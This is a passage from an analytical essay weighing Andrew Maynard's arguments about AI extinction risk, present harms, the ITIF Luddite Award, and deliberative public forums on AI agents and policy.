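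A more promising reply is that working on a bigger problem doesn't necessarily do more good. Suppose a research programme could cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth of its present level. If the risk is 1%, the programme saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If it is one in a million, the programme saves 80. A public health measure certain to save 1,000 people is worse than the programme in the first case and better in the second, so the choice still depends on a probability that can't be measured. It also depends on whether the research would achieve anything at all, which is unknown too.

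### Priority for what cannot be undone

People who put extinction first often argue from its irreversibility rather than the number of deaths. A company can withdraw a biased hiring tool, compensate the applicants, and perhaps build a better tool as a result. After extinction, nobody would be left to learn from what went wrong. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, a loss that a count of eight billion deaths leaves out.

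The argument is especially strong against Maynard because responsiveness, the last part of his framework, depends on seeing an effect and then changing course. With extinction, people have to rely almost entirely on anticipation and act before the evidence is in. The International AI Safety Report states this difficulty fairly in a passage quoted in TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*. It says that early precautions may prove unnecessary, but warns that a society that waits for proof could be caught unprepared by a fast-moving danger.

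The irreversibility of extinction does not settle how to weigh it against present harms either. Many smaller harms are also permanent for the people who suffer them, such as a teenager who loses years to one. A more serious problem is that anyone can describe an irreversible catastrophe and attach a tiny probability to it. If irreversibility always took priority, people would have to set their priorities by whichever story was most lurid. A sensible rule is to set a low bar for investigating a catastrophe and a higher one for sacrificing other things to prevent it. Extinction by AI easily warrants investigation, given how many serious researchers think it possible. Maynard's 2021 warning about distraction is a good objection only to people who would go well beyond that.

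### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics are harsher than Maynard and say that extinction talk serves the companies building AI. A product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth a lot of money, and debate about the distant future distracts from what the companies are doing now. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) attributes the field's habit of bold predictions partly to the temptation to exploit the economic and political turmoil around AI.

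This is probably partly true, but a motive for making a claim does not make it false, and many of the people making this one have no such motive. MIRI, for example, wants governments to stop the companies. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, explained that he does not expect AI to cause extinction. He had read the statement as saying that AI, like those other dangers, should be taken seriously without panic, and the headlines about extinction surprised him.

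Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such headlines crowd out other worries. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants were also much more concerned about those immediate harms than about extinction. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Fabrizio Gilardi concluded that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'", which is close to what Maynard wrote in early 2025.

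Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and similarly found that concern rises when a message is about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, strained relationships and poor mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. If so, even a campaigner who cares only about extinction has a reason to talk about the harms on Maynard's list.

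The experiments are good evidence that a scary headline doesn't stop readers worrying about other things, but they don't measure the effect of years of such headlines. Maynard's complaint was also at least partly about institutions with limited time and money. A parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings, and a research council has a fixed budget. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further than the experiments and proposes generally assuming that claims of distraction are false, though it allows that distraction sometimes happens.

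The 2021 essay contains evidence for that view. Maynard credited Bostrom's vision with inspiring massive investment in safe and ethical AI, and wrote that concern about existential risk had "buoyed along" five years of work on AI ethics. Much of that work was about bias, justice and accountability, the same issues he said a focus on superintelligence obscures.

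## His case for a broader and less polarized conversation

In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, put "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse on the shortlist for its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for the year's worst ideas against technology. The award is named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, and ITIF (2015) wrote that their modern successors have replaced sledgehammers with something more powerful, "bad ideas". The other nine nominees included campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", states that had outlawed red light cameras, and Wyoming, for banning citizen science.

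The alarmists won the month-long public vote with 27%. ITIF (2016) argued that such warnings distract people from the benefits of AI and could discourage investment in it. Its president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were not Luddites themselves, but said they had given "aid and comfort" to people who were.

### "Count me in!"

Maynard (2015) replied in *If Elon Musk is a Luddite, count me in!* two days after the nominations, before the vote was over. He noted that Musk's company SpaceX had landed a rocket on the day Musk was nominated, and he counted Bill Gates among those accused of being Luddites. He answered ITIF that people can voice concern about a technology without rejecting it, and that societies have suffered serious harm from ignoring those who did. He cited *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2002 report by the European Environment Agency with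 a sequel in 2013. The two volumes describe innovations such as asbestos and industrial chemicals called PCBs, which damaged lives and environments after people overlooked or ignored early warnings.

These cases are real, but a list of warnings that people wrongly ignored doesn't show how many other warnings were false, and ITIF thought this one was. Asbestos had also made people ill, whereas in 2015 no superintelligent machine had harmed anyone. The cases do support the more modest point that insulting the person who gives a warning is a poor way to find out whether it is true.

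His example from gene editing is better. That same month, the American and Chinese academies of science and Britain's Royal Society held a summit on editing the human genome. The organisers said it would be irresponsible to make heritable edits in patients until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. Maynard asked whether the organisers were neo-Luddites or responsible scientists, and chose the latter. But they had done more than voice concern, because they opposed such edits until specific conditions were met.

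Phys.org reprinted the essay as *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite* (2015). In it, Maynard complains that Musk did not go far enough. Musk had just helped to launch OpenAI, hoping that AI would develop more responsibly if more people worked on it. Maynard objects that this still treats more innovation as the answer to the problems of innovation. His objection has held up well, since OpenAI's chief executive was claiming nine years later to know how to build AGI.

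### What the Luddites were angry about

In May 2023 Maynard returned to the subject in The Conversation, and this time he defended the Luddites themselves. They were skilled users of the textile technology of their day. They objected to the way wealthy industrialists were using new machines to take away their livelihoods and professional identity. (Ned Ludd, their supposed leader, may never have existed.)

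In 2015 Maynard defended three famous and powerful men, mostly by showing that they liked technology. In 2023 he also sided with people who could lose their trades. Under his definition of risk, that loss counts even if the machines make society richer.

He included people who reject some technologies, such as the young members of New York's Luddite Club, who prefer flip phones and paper books. He also quoted the psychologist Chellis Glendinning, who wrote in 1990 of "a desperate people seeking to protect the livelihoods, communities, and families we love". He found parts of her manifesto contentious, but thought all these groups shared the idea that technology does harm when people develop it irresponsibly. That may understate their differences. Someone who thinks screens damage mental health may want no phone at all, rather than a more responsibly designed one, and a conversation that includes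 her has to allow for that.

His sympathy doesn't extend to breaking things. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Advanced Technology Transitions* lists a post he wrote after people torched a Waymo in San Francisco, in which he says that burning driverless cars won't help build a better future. Most people would agree, but the original Luddites had few alternatives, since trade unions were illegal and hardly any workers could vote. Asking people to talk instead of smashing machines is fair only if talking can change something.

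### Where he wants people to talk

On his Substack, Maynard calls for spaces where people can discuss the future without fear of being "shut down, or marginalized, or shamed", or of having their ideas measured against "rigid ideologies". The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Guiding principles* make this a rule called "Respectful Inclusivity": everyone may have something valuable to contribute, whatever their social status, and participants should have the humility to listen to people who think, believe and behave differently.

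He was doing something like this well before he wrote about AGI. In a 2009 guest post on his blog, Jim Thomas of the ETC Group asked what Ned Ludd would do about governing technology. The ETC Group is a campaigning organisation that is far more hostile to new technologies than Maynard is.

The principles offer less guidance on how a group should reject a bad idea. One is that participants should stay within the limits of what is physically possible, which rules out perpetual motion but little that people actually argue about. People also disagree about what counts as "rigid ideology." Some of MIRI's critics would call its researchers' view of superintelligence a creed, while the researchers would say they based it on evidence.

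Maynard gives universities a special role. According to the ASU Future of Being Human initiative, his early 2025 post "Universities need to step up their AGI game" argues that they must choose whether to be leaders or bystanders as Sam Altman and others push towards advanced AI. In August 2024, he had already revived an old concept note for a university-based School of Advanced Technology Transitions. Universities have some advantages because they employ philosophers and nurses as well as engineers, and they don't have to release a product. But AI is disrupting them too, and the notes to AI for U's *Imagining the Future of Higher Education with Andrew Maynard* describe the challenges it poses to universities as existential.

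Maynard's own initiative, ASU's Future of Being Human, joined the Thunderbird School of Global Management in August 2026. Its staff say in *Future of Being Human moves to the Thunderbird School of Global Management* that they want to reimagine global leadership for an age of AI. That could be useful, but training leaders is different from getting them to listen to a wider range of people.

### The open letters and the alarm of 2026

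The debate he wanted has since become much louder. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which Musk signed, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) followed in May, with the one-sentence statement on extinction that Bruce Schneier signed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that out-of-control AI development could kill everyone. Headlines such as CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* brought the worry to a wide audience.

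Maynard appears to have taken no public position on any of these. His Luddite essay came out two months after the pause letter and doesn't mention it. On Bluesky in the autumn of 2025, he posted about AI-written emails, people's attachments to chatbots, whether universities should do more about the mental health risks of AI, and his new book, but not about the proposed prohibition.

His earlier statements offer reasons both to support and to reject the 2025 call. Under the call, the prohibition would be lifted only after broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely, and strong public support. The gene-editing scientists set almost the same two conditions in 2015, and Maynard called them responsible at the time. But in 2023 he told his Washington audience that nobody can stop transformative AI. If he believes that about superintelligence too, he has a reason to reject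 the call, but he would need to explain why the same approach made sense for embryos.

### Who should be heard, and what to call them

Maynard argues that more kinds of people should be heard, that people should drop hostile labels, and that wider discussion leads to better decisions. Someone could accept one of these claims and doubt another.

There is a strong case for hearing more people even if it improves nothing, because AI will affect people who had no part in designing it, and it seems fair that they get a say. Many don't think they have one. In an April 2026 article for *The Wall Street Journal*, excerpted by Currier, Senator Bernie Sanders cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good and only 5% felt represented by those leading its development. People outside the industry also know things developers don't, as Maynard and Dudley argued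 from the history of nanotechnology.

As for labels, ITIF made Maynard's case for him when it gave a Luddite Award to people it said were not Luddites. The argument underneath the label deserved a hearing, and it has not held up well. ITIF feared that doomsday talk would scare away money, but over the next decade the warnings grew louder while investment soared. (Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, but AI has hardly been short of funds.)

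Maynard's own record on this is mixed. His 2021 warning about distraction resembles ITIF's complaint that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts people from the benefits. An important difference is that he was criticising an idea, while ITIF was mocking people. But his book with Abbott uses the phrase "doomsday determinism", which no one at MIRI would use to describe their own view. There is also little evidence on whether politer language would make the two sides agree more.

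### Does wider discussion lead to better decisions?

This is the hardest of the three claims to support. Maynard's ASU Future of Being Human initiative doesn't try to prove it with numbers. It lists "private conversations that shift decisions" among its most important results, and says such results are real but "structurally resistant to measurement". That may be true, but it means outsiders can't check them.

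The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has tried to be more systematic. Its *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The lab recruited 503 people in nationally representative samples of the United States and India. It used Deliberative Polling, in which participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups, question experts, and then give their considered opinions. Academics and civil society organisations vetted the materials. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part.

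Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They wanted agents to ask about their culture and adapt to it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants didn't want agents to infer their culture from their location or language. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

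These answers are sensible, and more useful to a designer than a poll showing that people are nervous. They suggest that the public can handle the subject. In a report on an earlier forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) also found that some opinions changed substantially after deliberation, and participants in every country rated the event at least 8 out of 10.

But the published accounts don't include an example of a company changing a product because of the forum, so they don't show that considered opinions led to better decisions. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests the results confirmed what the company already planned to do. The organisers also don't describe a control group, so it's hard to know how much of any change in opinion came from the discussion.

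In a hypothetical example, support for an approval rule rises from 60% to 75% among participants during a forum. Over the same period, perhaps because of a scandal in the news, it rises from 60% to 70% among similar people who didn't take part. The forum then accounts for only 5 of the 15 points.

The same lab ran a deliberation with control groups a month earlier. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the Colorado Consumer AI Act, and the researchers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. That is a sounder way to measure whether discussion changes minds, but it doesn't measure whether the new opinions are wiser. The discussion was also about a law on algorithms that make decisions on matters such as jobs and housing, not about AGI.

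### Speed, false balance and power

An obvious objection is that discussion is too slow. The Collective Intelligence Project, one of the forum's partners, acknowledges in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that "deployment is happening right now" while people debate how much autonomy agents should have.

The discussion itself may move quickly enough for its advice to stay useful. Meta had a summary of the November forum online by 17 March 2026, about four months later. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks that AI can handle grows by about half in that time, and at twice that pace it slightly more than doubles. Even that growth wouldn't make advice about approval buttons obsolete. Turning the advice into rules takes much longer. Maynard's answer is the agile regulation he proposed in 2023, which needs a government willing to use it. In July 2025 he wrote that the White House's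 AI Action Plan put speed, power and American supremacy ahead of "pretty much everything else".

Another objection is that a less polarized conversation drifts towards the middle, and the middle can be wrong. If one engineer says a bridge will collapse and another says it is safe, letting half the traffic across is a bad compromise. In *Artificial intelligence is the opposite of education*, Beetham asks of AI in teaching, "what if there is no middle ground?" The same question applies to superintelligence. If MIRI is right, building it a little more carefully would still kill everyone.

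Maynard doesn't seem to have answered this objection directly, but he could answer it well. A group can listen to everyone without having to compromise, and the gene-editing summit brought people together and still ended with a refusal. He makes the objection more tempting when he presents pessimists and optimists as making opposite errors, as he and Abbott do in their book, because that implies the truth lies between them.

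The most serious problem is that companies need not listen. After the pause letter, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to pausing AI development (Mollman, 2023). More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the labs carried on. Six months later, its organiser, Max Tegmark, blamed a "race to the bottom" among the companies (The Guardian, 2023).

Maynard's work on risk innovation offers a partial reply: a company that disregards what people value may see its product fail. That risk gives a company a reason to care whether customers want an approval button, but much less reason to abandon a race, since it would lose the market and the others would keep going. The companies in the Stanford forum asked how people want to use agents, not whether anyone should build AGI, and they did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

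The Colorado deliberation, though narrow, is a more promising model than the industry forum because a legislature can bind companies that would prefer not to listen. A version for AGI would have to let people say that companies shouldn't build it, and lawmakers would have to be willing to act on that answer.
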